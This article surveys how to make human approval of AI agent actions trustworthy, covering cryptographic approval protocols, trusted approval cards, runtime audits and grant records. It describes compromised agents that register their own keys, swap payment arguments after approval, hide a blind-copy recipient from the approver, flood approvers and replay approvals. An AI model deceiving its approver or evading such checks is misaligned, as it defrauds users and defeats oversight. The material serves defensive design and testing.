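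W3C makes authenticators responsible for ensuring that no operation happens without the user's consent, but a gesture is the most an authenticator can detect.

The service also has to trust the authenticator's report that the gesture took place. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the service required user verification and received it in thousands of trials with nobody present, because a program was simulating the phone. That is a sensible way to run a test, but it shows why a firm should care what kind of device it registers. WebAuthn supports *attestation*, in which the device supplies evidence of its make or type at registration.

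### The independence test

Two-factor login works because somebody who steals a password doesn't thereby get the phone. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents. They assume that an attacker controls everything the agent can reach, including its memory, its tools, the chat and the computer it runs on. An approval is independent only if this attacker cannot:

- *read* it, by obtaining a response that the service would still accept
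- *forge* it, by computing a response without the user
- *answer* it, by responding through a channel the agent can use
- *replay* it, by using one response twice or in another session

(They also require that the attacker cannot alter what the approver sees or switch the action afterwards, which the next section covers.) Five common kinds of approval do very differently:

| Approval | Can the agent read it? | Forge it? | Answer it? | Replay it? |
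| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-time code typed into the chat | Yes | No, if the code's secret is elsewhere | Yes, by passing the code on | No, if each code works once |
| Software key on the agent's computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | It can simply sign again |
| Security key in that computer | No | No | Only if somebody touches it | No |
| Key on a separate phone | No | No | No | No |

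Once the manager types the one-time code into the chat, the agent can submit it with a payment to the stranger. This is the least obvious failure because the code comes from the manager's phone and the agent couldn't have calculated it.

Whether the security key counts as independent is more of a judgment call. An agent confined to a sandbox on that computer cannot touch the key. Neither can an agent that has taken over the whole computer, but it can send the key its own request just as the manager is about to sign in somewhere. Because the key has no screen to show what is being signed, the manager touches it and signs the agent's request. Kodathala and colleagues count the whole computer as within the agent's reach, so by their standard no key there is independent.

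Approval from a phone can prove that a person took part only while the key stays on the phone. W3C (2025) describes *synced passkeys*, which work on several of a user's devices. If the agent runs on one of these devices, the key is back within the agent's reach. An approver should use a passkey that cannot leave the phone, and should not let the agent operate the phone through screen mirroring.

Kodathala and colleagues built a *step-up gateway*, a separate program that holds risky calls until the user approves them on a phone. They compared it with a confirmation window drawn by trusted code on the agent's own computer. The two gave the same results in 137 of 140 scenario comparisons. The other three differed only because the phone version also offered lasting permissions.

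These results may understate the phone's value, because a phone should help when an attack takes over the computer's display, and none of the tested attacks did. Hossen's agent could click whatever the user could click. A firm therefore needs the phone if its assistant controls the mouse, but a trusted window may be enough if the assistant only calls a few tools.

Many developers have neither. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten popular agent runtimes, including the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph. One had no approval step. In most of the others, the approval code runs in the same process as the agent, so it fails the independence test by design. As far as they could tell from the programming interfaces, none of the ten produces a signed record of an approval. The runtimes store a plain "approved" flag, which nobody can later use to establish that a person was involved.

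### Whoever registers first

A signature proves that a registered key was used, so an attacker who can register a key does not need to forge a signature. Suppose the firm installs the assistant on Monday and the manager plans to set up the phone on Friday. If the approval service accepts the first key that anyone offers for the manager's account, a misled assistant could register its own key on Tuesday. From then on, it can approve its own requests with valid signatures.

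Kodathala and colleagues call this *enrolment squatting*. Their gateway prevents it by requiring a one-time token for the first key, and the user receives that token by a route the agent cannot reach. Email would not work for the invoice assistant, because it reads the firm's mail and would see the token before the manager did. Somebody could give the manager the token on paper instead.

They also checked the gateway's design with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a security protocol for attacks and can prove that there are none. With registration closed, Tamarin proved that nothing could run without an approval that covered it, assuming that the approval page was honest and that the user relied on the trusted part of it. When they removed only the registration rule, Tamarin found an attack in which the agent registers first.

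Keys added later need the same care. Adding a second phone should require approval from the first, since a new approver greatly increases what somebody can authorise. If a phone is lost and the firm restores access by sending a reset link to the mailbox, the assistant can use the link. A spare security key, registered in advance and locked in a drawer, avoids that.

### Permission by choosing

A person can approve access as part of a task, without answering a separate permission prompt. For example, when someone attaches a file to an email, the operating system can open a window listing the files and give the mail program only the one the person picks. The program needs no general permission to read the disk.

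*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) generalised this idea with *access control gadgets*, buttons that a program places in its own window but that the system controls. Pressing a camera button, for example, both takes the picture and gives the program permission to use the camera, because the system can verify that a real person pressed a button with that meaning.

A system window would also have suited Hardy's compiler. By choosing a file in the window, the customer would have given the compiler a capability for that file instead of its name, as Hardy wanted.

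The system has to match each click to the request the person meant to allow. *Aware: Preventing Abuse of Privacy-Sensitive Sensors via Operation Bindings* describes a simpler scheme that allows whatever request comes immediately after a user's click. A malicious program can send its request first and use a click that the person meant for another program. Gadgets avoid this ambiguity, but application developers have to adopt them.

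The firm could use the same approach for payments. Its privileged process could display the confirmed suppliers, and the manager's choice of the paper supplier would create permission for one payment to that supplier. This suits a manager who is at the computer and starts each payment. It doesn't help with a supplier who isn't on the list yet, and it fails if the agent can operate the mouse.

### The secret-use problem

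A ceremony is wasted if the agent can read the bank's access key and call the bank directly.

In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe a general problem that can be called the *secret-use problem*. An agent has to cause an operation that needs a secret, such as an access key, without ever gaining the ability to repeat operations with that secret on its own. They call this ability *reusable authority*. An agent has it if it holds the secret, or anything derived from the secret that the outside service would accept more than once, such as a login token.

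Their solution, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), adds a *custodian*, a program that stores the secret in encrypted form and uses it on the agent's behalf. A payment to the paper supplier would go like this:

1. The agent writes an ordinary call to the bank, with a label in place of the access key.
2. Software outside the agent rewrites the call as a standard description, *o*, containing everything that affects what the bank will do. The custodian issues *r*, a random value that it will accept once, within a few minutes.
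3. The manager's device displays *o*. If the manager approves, the authenticator signs a digest that covers both values.
4. The same gesture makes the authenticator produce another value, from which the device derives a key that unlocks the custodian's store. The device sends the signature and the unlocking key to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
5. The custodian marks *r* as used, recalculates the digest from the description it received and checks the signature.
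6. It unlocks the bank's access key, makes the payment and gives the agent only the result.

The digest in step 3 is

β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*))

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins values end to end, and the label is a fixed text that keeps signatures made for other purposes from counting here. If the agent changes the account number after the manager has signed, H(*o*) changes, so β changes and the signature no longer matches. If the agent sends the same approval again, the custodian refuses it because *r* is used up.

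Step 4 distinguishes SUDP from a proxy that adds credentials to requests. Such a proxy always holds a usable key and controls when it is used. SUDP's custodian cannot open its store until the manager's authenticator has taken part, so a thief who copies the store gets only encrypted data.

### Seven properties

Yu and colleagues define seven properties for judging any solution. They regard the first four in the table as essential:

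| Property | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Authorisation verifiability | Every operation traces back to an approval attributable to the user |
| Operation binding | An approval for one operation cannot cause a different one |
| Use boundedness | Nothing exceeds the limits the user approved |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | Taking over the agent does not reveal the secret |
| Confidentiality under storage breach | Copying the custodian's stored files does not reveal the secret |
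| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | Reading the custodian's memory while it works does not reveal the secret |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period is no use in another |

SUDP alone cannot protect against memory compromise, because the custodian has to hold the bank's key in readable form while it makes the payment. That protection requires a *trusted execution environment*, which is special hardware that shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine. SUDP also cannot provide rotation forward secrecy unless the firm regularly replaces the access key and the bank stops accepting the old one.

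Yu and colleagues prove that the remaining properties hold under standard cryptographic assumptions. For approvals, they show that with *N* registered keys and *q* requests, the probability that the custodian accepts something the user did not authorise, or accepts one random value twice, is at most

*N*·ε₁ + ε₂ + *q*²/2^λ

Here ε₁ is the chance of forging a signature, ε₂ is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, and λ is the length of *r* in bits. The last term is the chance that the custodian draws the same random value twice. With 128-bit values and a billion requests, it is less than one in 10²⁰.

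So an attack on the mathematics is unlikely to break SUDP. The proofs also assume that the description includes everything that matters to the bank and that the device displays it faithfully, and a programmer could easily get either wrong. Yu and colleagues wrote the proofs by hand and leave checking them by computer to future work.

Yu and colleagues also rated ten other systems and approaches against the seven properties. Credential proxies often kept the secret away from the agent but didn't tie each use to a user's approval. Delegation protocols recorded approvals but left the agent holding something it could reuse. The ratings rely on public documentation and the researchers' own definitions, so SUDP was likely to score well.

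In their speed test, a complete SUDP call took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with an ordinary access key. Everything ran on one machine, and software stood in for the authenticator, so these figures exclude network delay and the time a person takes to respond. The added computing time is negligible compared with the time the manager needs to find the phone, read the request and decide.

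SUDP has some gaps that a firm would have to deal with itself. The result returned to the agent may contain authority that the agent can use again. For example, if the approved operation is "create a new access key" and the bank's reply includes the key, the agent now has a key it can reuse. Yu and colleagues also allow another agent to act as the approver, so a valid SUDP signature is evidence that a person took part only if the firm registered a person's device. SUDP will also carry out a payment to the false account if the manager approves it.

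### A key for the agent itself

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, also objects to agents holding reusable secrets, but gives the agent its own keys. A separate program keeps one key per service in secure hardware and signs requests for the agent. The harness supplies the origin of each request, as a browser does for a person, so a misled model cannot get a signature for an unrelated website by giving a false origin.

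The user signs a *mandate* with a passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, when the permission ends and which actions need fresh approval. Routine requests need only the mandate. For a listed high-risk action, the program sends a summary to the user's phone to sign, and that signature is valid only for that action. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second mandate must be a subset of the first, which fits the no-widening rule.

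The bank does not have to support SUDP, because the custodian uses the bank's ordinary access key. Agent Authenticator would need services, or the identity providers they rely on, to recognise and check agents' signatures. The bank could then distinguish a payment that a person had approved from one the agent had made under its mandate, which is impossible when both arrive with the same access key.

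But Ganesan has not built a full version of Agent Authenticator and reports no measurements. He examines five real incidents and judges that the design would have blocked or contained all of them. One was Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected software packages. Ganesan reasons, plausibly, that the worm would have failed because a person would have had to approve each publication.

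Ganesan also points out that although secure hardware stops other programs from copying a key, most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature. Malicious software on the same machine might therefore pass itself off as the agent, but it still could not supply the fresh human approval that a high-risk action needs.

### Work while nobody is there

People use agents partly so that work continues while they do something else. If every payment needs a touch, invoices that arrive on Friday evening wait until Monday, and the manager may doubt that the assistant is useful.

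Tests by Kodathala and colleagues give a rough idea of how often this would happen. On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, their gateway averaged about 0.75 approval requests per task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 depending on the kind of work. The agents finished every task, but a program answered the requests immediately. If the requests had gone to a person who was asleep, a large share of the tasks would have been delayed.

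The usual reply is that a ceremony can approve a limited grant in advance. SUDP lets the user sign a permission for one use, several uses or any number until an expiry date, and Agent Authenticator's mandates serve a similar purpose. Suppose the manager signs a grant for three payments of at most $1,000 each to the paper supplier. The assistant can then pay the supplier's invoices over the weekend. Even if a planted email misleads the assistant, it can pay out at most $3,000 under that grant, and only to the paper supplier.

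For a small firm, this might mean one ceremony per supplier every few months. Only invoices from new suppliers would still have to wait for a person.

A grant makes each approval matter more. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated a careless approver, who approved 30% of requests without reading them, one kind of attack succeeded 30% of the time without grants and 70% with them, because one careless approval also covered later uses. For a simulated approver who usually noticed the important details, grants reduced the same attack from 20% to zero. The error rates were assumptions, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference between the two approvers makes sense. A firm should ask for these approvals rarely, and when the manager can read the requests properly.

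A standing grant also weakens one of SUDP's protections. The approval contains the key that unlocks the custodian's store, so the custodian has to keep that key in memory for as long as the grant lasts. This gives an attacker weeks, instead of a fraction of a second, to break into the custodian's memory and find the key.

Finally, a grant that the manager signed in October does not show that anyone looked at a payment in November. Agent Authenticator's signatures use one marker for an action within the mandate and another for an action that a person has just approved. A bank could then accept the mandate for a $90 paper bill but require the marker for a person's approval before it sends money to a new account.

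## What an approval commits to and what the approver sees

Suppose the assistant asks to pay a new supplier, and the manager approves by touching the phone's sensor. The resulting signature is good evidence that somebody with the manager's phone took part. But it offers little protection if the assistant can then pay a different account, or if the screen showed a different payment.

*Effect binding* makes an approval valid for only one exact action. A *trusted display* is an approval screen produced by code the agent cannot influence. The firm needs both. Without a trusted display, the manager might sign the stranger's payment while reading a description of the supplier's. Even with one, the assistant could change the payment after the manager reads it, unless the approval is bound to that payment.

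### Codes for one amount and one payee

Banks faced this problem before AI agents existed. An ordinary one-time code works for any payment, so a thief who tricks somebody into revealing one can use it for their own payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) therefore requires *dynamic linking* for many online payments. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both, so changing either one invalidates it. Each code works only once. The provider must also protect the integrity of what the payer sees, which comes close to requiring a trusted display.

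The regulation doesn't prescribe a method. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has explained that the payer's own device doesn't have to calculate the code.

For a batch of payments, the code has to cover the total and the payees, but it doesn't have to cover each payee's share. A provider that met only this minimum would not notice if somebody moved money between payees in the batch.

Providers may skip the code for payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries, but the payer must pass strong authentication to create or change that list. The firm's confirmed accounts work similarly. Providers may also skip the code for payments of up to €30, as long as such payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Without that condition, a thief could split a large payment into many small ones.

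An amount and a payee describe a payment fairly well, but an approval for an agent's actions has to cover more than that. An email, for example, has a body, attachments and perhaps several recipients.

### One call through the step-up gateway

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built extends the idea to any tool call. For the new supplier, it works like this:

1. The assistant sends the payment call to the gateway and may add an explanation in its own words.
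2. The gateway rewrites the call in a *canonical form*, a standard version in which equivalent calls look the same. This contains the tool, the kind of effect, every argument with its type, every recipient, the session and an expiry time. It leaves out the assistant's explanation.
3. The gateway's policy allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the canonical form and gives the assistant only an identifier.
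4. The gateway calculates a *digest*, or hash, of the canonical form.
5. The manager opens the gateway's approval page on the phone. The gateway draws a *card* from the stored call.
6. The manager approves, and the phone signs a challenge calculated from the digest, the identifier and a value the gateway has not used before.
7. The assistant asks again with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the call it stored.

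The last step prevents the assistant from getting approval for one account and then substituting another. If the assistant sends different arguments with the identifier, the gateway finds that the digests don't match and runs nothing.

In symbols, let Δ be the canonical form. The digest and the challenge are

*h* = H(J(Δ))

*c* = H(J(label, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*))

where H is a hash function and J writes data in a fixed format with named fields. The label is a constant, *id* is the identifier and *n* is the fresh value. If the manager also approves a standing grant, *g* is the digest of that grant.

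The named fields show where each value begins and ends. If the gateway joined the values end to end, an identifier of 12 followed by 3 would look the same as an identifier of 1 followed by 23, and one signature might fit two approvals.

SUDP uses a similar digest, and Kodathala and colleagues do not claim to have invented this kind of approval. They built the gateway mainly to measure what each part contributes.

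### What belongs on the card

Two different calls should never produce the same card. If *R*(Δ) is the card for a call, then *R*(Δ₁) = *R*(Δ₂) should be possible only when Δ₁ = Δ₂. The gateway therefore displays the type of each value, so that the word "true" and the logical value *true* look different. It follows several other rules:

- The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path that the call affects.
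- Invisible characters appear as visible marks. The card cuts long values short, with a warning and a button to show the rest.
- Argument names chosen by the agent appear in their own section, where they cannot pass for the gateway's labels.
- The agent's explanation starts out hidden, in a box marked as untrusted.

The phone's authenticator signs the challenge but does not display it, so the manager has to trust the page that shows the card. Kodathala and colleagues state this as an assumption in their formal proofs. When they removed it, the proof tool found an attack in which the page showed one card and had the phone sign for another. When they instead let the approver rely on the agent's explanation, the tool found an attack in which the agent described a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice. In both attacks the signature was valid for the action that ran, so a valid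 signature does not prove what the approver read.

### The copy that the description left out

In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, but an attacker controls the agent. The agent prepares the email as requested and adds a blind copy to the attacker's address. Its description for the approver is accurate except that it leaves out the blind copy.

Kodathala and colleagues showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers, as some real products already use them. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description, but refused it when they saw the gateway's card, which named both recipients in the title and warned that there were two.

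The example comes from a larger test with 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked a little suspicious. Models from nine vendors, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, made 6,120 decisions in all. They refused 30% of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. Every model improved, including the weakest, which went from 13% to 90%.

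Better reasoning could not have closed much of this gap. When the models saw only the description, they caught none of the attacks that used an extra recipient, a false account of the action or hidden text, because the description gave no sign of them. One attack's description was identical to that of a harmless request. With the card, the models did worst on plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped, and refused 88% of them.

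The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The messages contained placeholders instead of real text, which the card displayed, and the models objected to sending them. Excluding these cases, Kodathala and colleagues put the rate at about 2%. Still, a card that shows more gives an approver more to object to, and a mistaken refusal can delay an urgent task such as paying an invoice due today.

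### If the approver believes the agent

In a second set of tests, Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials with simulated people, combining 28 attack scenarios with nine approval designs and several kinds of approver. One approver compared the whole card with the task. Another read only the main fields and missed each kind of difference at a rate the researchers chose. A third believed whatever the agent wrote. The researchers decided whether an attack had succeeded by checking what the mock tools had done, and ignored the agent's report.

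After the approval, some attacks replaced the arguments, reused the approval or redirected a file link. All three worked every time when the approval covered a session instead of a particular call, and none worked against the gateway. A one-time code did not protect against changed arguments, because the code isn't tied to a call.

They also replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo, with the agent falsely describing the attacker's action as the one the user wanted. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

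| What the screen shows | Approver compares the screen with the task | Approver believes the agent's words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's description only | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Full card and agent's description | 3% | 54% |
| Full card without the description | 3% | 5% |

The remaining 3% were actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page.

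Adding an accurate card next to a false description did not help an approver who believed the agent. The simplest remedy is to leave the description out. Doing so made almost no difference in the separate test with language models, because the models relied on the card when they had one. The study does not show whether people behave more like those models or like the approver who believed the agent.

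The payee-and-amount screen looks reasonable in this test, but it did worse in another, where the agent described its actions honestly and the simulated person read only the main fields. In that test, 20% of attacks succeeded with this screen, compared with 6% with the full card. An attacker can put the harmful content in the body of an email, which the payee-and-amount screen doesn't show.

These experiments involved no human subjects. The approver who compares everything is better than any real person, and the other approvers' error rates are assumptions. The compromised agent used one fixed technique in each scripted scenario, whereas a real attacker could try several. The results are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a manager would make a mistake.

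### What runs after a pause

In their audit of ten agent runtimes, Kodathala and colleagues also tested whether someone could change a call after a person had approved it. They replaced the model with a script, so the results describe the software, not any model's behaviour.

They could measure binding in eight cases:

| Runtime | Result | Which call runs after approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | The approved one; it refuses different arguments |
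| AutoGen, approval of code | Pass | Exactly the approved code |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | The one the server kept |
| Google ADK | Partial | The approved one, unless somebody edits the stored session |
| LangGraph | Fail | Whatever is in the saved state when the run resumes |
| Agno | Fail | Whatever is in the saved state when the run resumes |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Whatever is in the message history that the caller supplies |
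| CrewAI, check before each tool call | Fail, low severity | The approved one, unless a later piece of code changes it |

LangGraph and Agno store a paused call and run it when they receive a bare "approve". Anyone who can change the stored call before it runs can turn an approved payment to a supplier into a payment to a stranger. Another researcher had reported this problem in Agno versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues found it again in 3.1.3, the newest version they tested.

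Five runtimes also failed to fully enforce single use. An approval worked only once during a normal run, but restoring an earlier saved state made it valid again. Giving each approval its own identifier and recording its use outside the saved state would prevent this.

None of the seven cases where flooding could be measured had a limit on approval requests. In five runtimes, one model turn could produce 20 pending approvals.

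The audit covers the runtimes' default behaviour, and a careful developer could close several of these gaps. Kodathala and colleagues also wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but did not run them, so the audit does not include results for those three.

Gaps can also appear within one project. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from the documentation site of the content management system TYPO3, describes a project that compared digests when people approved actions on one screen, but a second screen supplied no digest to compare. The project could also run an approved destructive call after failing to save the approval, which left no record of who had approved it.

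The IETF draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a format for such records. A person signs the exact authorisation after a check such as a PIN, and an outside party can verify the receipt without relying on the agent's software or its operator. A bank in a dispute with the firm would find this receipt more convincing than an entry in the firm's own database.

### AP2, Microsoft's toolkit and MCP forms

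Kodathala and colleagues also tested three designs meant for wider use. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is for agents that shop. The merchant signs a description of the order, and the buyer signs two *mandates*, one for the purchase and one for the payment, each containing a hash of the order. The buyer sees the order on a *trusted surface*, a screen that must not use a language model. A buyer who will be away can sign limits in advance, and the agent then signs a final order within them.

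The second design is an approval protocol in the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) offers for enforcing fixed rules on agents. The third is *elicitation*, an MCP feature that lets a tool server ask the user a question by sending a form to the chat program.

AP2 rejected every attempt to get around the signed limits on payees, currencies and amounts. Microsoft's digest covers the whole action, so any later change invalidates the approval, and each approval works only once. A model's output cannot count as a human decision. Kodathala and colleagues considered this the strongest of the outside designs they tested.

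An MCP form has no such connection to an action. In their test, the server produced identical forms for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, and both payments went through after the user accepted. The SDK passed the earlier audit because the arguments stay on the server, where the agent cannot change them, but this does little to protect the user if the server writes a misleading form.

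Binding also depends on everyone calculating the same digest. The documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires a standard format for mandates because they pass through several systems and somebody may need to check them months later. Microsoft's toolkit writes decimal numbers in the format of one programming language. For three of five sample numbers, a checker written in another language would have calculated a different digest and refused a valid approval. This mismatch is inconvenient but does not let a false approval through.

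AP2's sample card shows a payee name that the merchant chose, but the mandate refers to the payee's identifier, so two payees with different identifiers can look the same to the buyer. The fault is in the sample, and AP2 already requires a trusted surface, but developers often copy samples.

MCP's software passed the server's text to the chat program unchanged, including hundreds of invisible characters and words that imitated trusted labels. Model Context Protocol (2025) forbids servers from using forms to collect passwords, access keys or payment credentials, and requires them to send the user to a web page outside the chat program instead. Barbettini and Dawson, who proposed the web-page method, included payments among its uses. But the ban covers only secrets, so a developer could obey it and still use a form to approve payments, since a plain "accept" is not a secret. The web page also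 doesn't help much if the firm has reason to distrust the server that wrote it.

**Limits over time.** An AP2 budget limits the total of several payments only if the developer keeps a record of earlier spending. Without that record, two payments that each fit the budget will both pass, even if together they exceed it. AP2 forbids a shopping agent from reusing advance permission unless it has received a rejection for its last attempt. Since the agent itself may have been misled, the programs that check mandates also need their own record. Microsoft's toolkit accepted 50 pending requests at once and left any limit to the surrounding software.

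### People who approve nearly everything

A manager who receives 50 requests in a day may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough clicking. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to an earlier Anthropic figure reported by Resilient Cyber. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97%.

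A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If only 3% of prompts should have been refused, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97%, and Anthropic thinks most of the prompts were for safe, routine commands.

Hyrax describes a test by Anthropic that is more informative because the commands were known to be dangerous. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, since testers let through about five in six commands even at the start. Perhaps they did not understand what the commands would do, or did not expect to find a dangerous one.

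Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of *plans*, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. That is plausible, although a developer may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Either way, people evidently do say no when asked about something they have an opinion on.

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews commands. It blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053, and Anthropic says auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic was explaining a change to its own product, so independent tests would help, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is very large. For routine commands in a coding session, the classifier looks like the better reviewer. It still let through 116 dangerous commands, and an attacker who can keep trying may learn what gets past it.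 Payments to new accounts are rare and hard to reverse, so the firm can reasonably ask a person to review them.

Attackers can deliberately tire the approver by making the agent send many requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this flooding always succeeded against a person who read only the main fields when the gateway had no limits. It still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time when the gateway had limits, including one pending card per session, six calls a minute and a lockout after three refusals.

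A small calculation helps to explain why. Suppose an approver wrongly accepts one bad request in five, and the gateway locks out the agent after three refusals. The chance that at least one of the three requests gets through is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

So the lockout prevents the 30th attempt but not the first three. Reducing the one-in-five error rate would help more, and so would refusing unlisted accounts unless someone other than the agent has started the process.

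Asking for approval less often can also let attacks through. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a person who becomes more likely to approve with each prompt in a session of ten tasks. Under their central assumption, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway never required approval, 35% when it required approval for everything, and 31% when it required approval only for amounts and new payees. Most of that 31% came from actions that no longer needed approval. The order of the last two changes under other assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation does not show how many prompts are best. For the invoice assistant, though, payments to new accounts are an obvious place to keep approval prompts.

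### Work that does not exist yet

In the cases so far, the approver could look at a finished action. But agents are often used to produce something nobody has seen yet. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) examines this problem for agents that sign code and documents.

A *hardware keystore* is a device that signs with a private key but never releases the key. This prevents a misled agent from stealing the key, but the device is another confused deputy because it will sign whatever arrives through a valid session. Sambrook and Sovio put a program in front of the device to decide which requests it may receive.

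Suppose the developer who maintains the firm's website has written and reviewed a patch, and wants an agent only to apply and sign it. Before the agent reads anything, she registers a hash of the patch through a function that the agent does not have. The program then checks each signature request against that hash without prompting her, and rejects any request that doesn't match.

In tests with three models, attacks using planted text succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials without these protections and in none with them. When the hardware keystore held the key but the checks were off, 22.2% of attempts to get a different document signed succeeded. The protections stopped all of these substitutions by comparing hashes, so this result should hold for other models too, provided that the right hash was registered.

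Now suppose she asks the agent to find a bug, fix it and sign the result. There is no patch to hash yet, because the agent hasn't written it. Sambrook and Sovio first have a model judge whether the signing request fits what she asked for. The model receives the file's name, size and part of its hash, but not its content. In one test, the user had asked for a signature on a file called contract.txt. When planted text substituted a file with an unrelated name, the judge stopped every attempt that reached it. When the substitute had a plausible name, such as a "final approved" version of the contract, the judge blocked none in 60 trials, and attacks succeeded about as often as without it.

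The system therefore sends every request without a registered hash to a person, even if the judge approves it. No attack succeeded under this rule, but no person took part in the test. The attackers' requests timed out, which the system treats as a refusal, and the test program approved the legitimate requests automatically. The result is good evidence that the requests wait for a decision, but the test did not measure whether a person would make the right one.

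If the developer's approval screen showed only what the judge saw, she would probably do no better than the judge did. The screen has to show the change itself, and she has to read it. That is manageable for a short fix, but if the change runs to several thousand lines, she should not sign until somebody has had time to review it properly.

Sambrook and Sovio suggest extending the first method to payments by committing to an amount and a recipient before the agent reads an invoice. For the paper supplier, the manager knows the recipient but may not know October's amount, so the firm could fix the account in advance and cap the amount.

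When a supplier is new, the manager may not know its correct account number. If the assistant takes the number from a stranger's false invoice, a trusted approval card will display it accurately and show that the firm has never paid it before. The manager's signature will be valid for exactly that payment. Before signing, the manager therefore still has to confirm the number another way, such as by calling a phone number that did not come from the invoice.

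## Recording grants and revoking them

Suppose the manager confirms the supplier's account number by phone and signs the approval. The approval service then creates a grant. When the assistant asks to use the grant weeks later, the authorisation gate must check stored records to see whether the grant covers this payment and whether anyone has revoked it.

### A grant for the paper supplier

Grant 17, which lets the assistant pay the paper supplier, could have these fields:

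| Field | Grant 17 | What could go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approver | The office manager | Nobody could check whether the person was entitled to approve it |
| Holder | The invoice assistant | Another agent could use the grant by giving its number |
| Action | Pay a supplier | The grant might also cover refunds or standing orders |
| Argument limits | The confirmed account only; US dollars; at most $1,000 per payment | The money could go to any account |
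| Count | Three payments | A misled assistant could pay $1,000 again and again |
| Expiry | 1 December 2026 | The permission could outlast the firm's dealings with the supplier |
| Parent grant | Grant 4, in which the owner lets the manager approve supplier payments | Grant 17 could survive after the manager had left |
| Proof of approval | The manager's signature over the other fields | Anyone able to edit the database could invent a grant |

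The number of payments made so far changes with each use, so the gate has to store it outside the signed record.

*Mandato* (2026) describes signed records like this one, with conditions on arguments and limits on use. Its gate uses no model to decide, and permits only calls that a grant covers. If the grant requires confirmation, a person must confirm the call first.

The expiry date protects the firm if everyone forgets about the grant. A permission with no end date is a *standing grant*. Bucci, Caballero and Karp warn in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that these grants accumulate and outlive the reasons for them. They argue that a grant should end as soon as its reason does, so the manager should withdraw grant 17 if the firm changes supplier in November.

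### Tokens, log entries and "always allow"

A *token* is what a program presents to a service to use a permission. One grant may produce several tokens, and a copied token often works as well as the original. If a service accepts a token without checking the grant behind it, withdrawing the grant has no effect on that token.

A log entry records a past event, such as the manager's approval of a payment in October. A gate that allowed new payments because it found similar approvals in the log would give the assistant permissions that nobody had approved.

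Clicking "always allow" gives an agent lasting permission, but the saved record may contain little more than the name of a tool. Harness designers could treat the click as a request for a grant with a default expiry and limits taken from the tool call shown to the user.

### A match that is too loose

Even a complete record won't prevent misuse if the gate matches calls against it too loosely. Suppose the supplier is called Northfield Paper, and the gate checks only that the payee's name begins with those words. A stranger who opens an account as "Northfield Paper Services" can receive payments under grant 17, even though the manager's signature is genuine and nobody has tampered with the record. The gate should require an exact match on the account number instead.

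A gate may also wrongly treat a field missing from the grant as unrestricted. For example, if a grant limits the amount but doesn't specify the account, the gate may allow any account. It should reject any call containing an argument that the grant neither limits nor explicitly leaves open.

Another mistake is to combine grants. Suppose grant 18 allows payments of up to $5,000 to the firm's landlord, and another grant allows smaller payments to its paper supplier. A gate that checks the account against one list and the amount against another might allow a $5,000 payment to the supplier, which neither grant permits. The gate should allow a call only if a single grant covers the action and every argument.

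### Rich Authorization Requests and delegation receipts

An OAuth scope names an operation but doesn't limit its values, such as the amount of a payment. *Rich Authorization Requests*, an OAuth extension published in 2023, lets a program specify those values in structured fields when it asks for permission. For a payment, the program can give the amount, the currency and the receiving account, and the user approves those details. Banks and the programs that call them still have to agree on what the fields mean.

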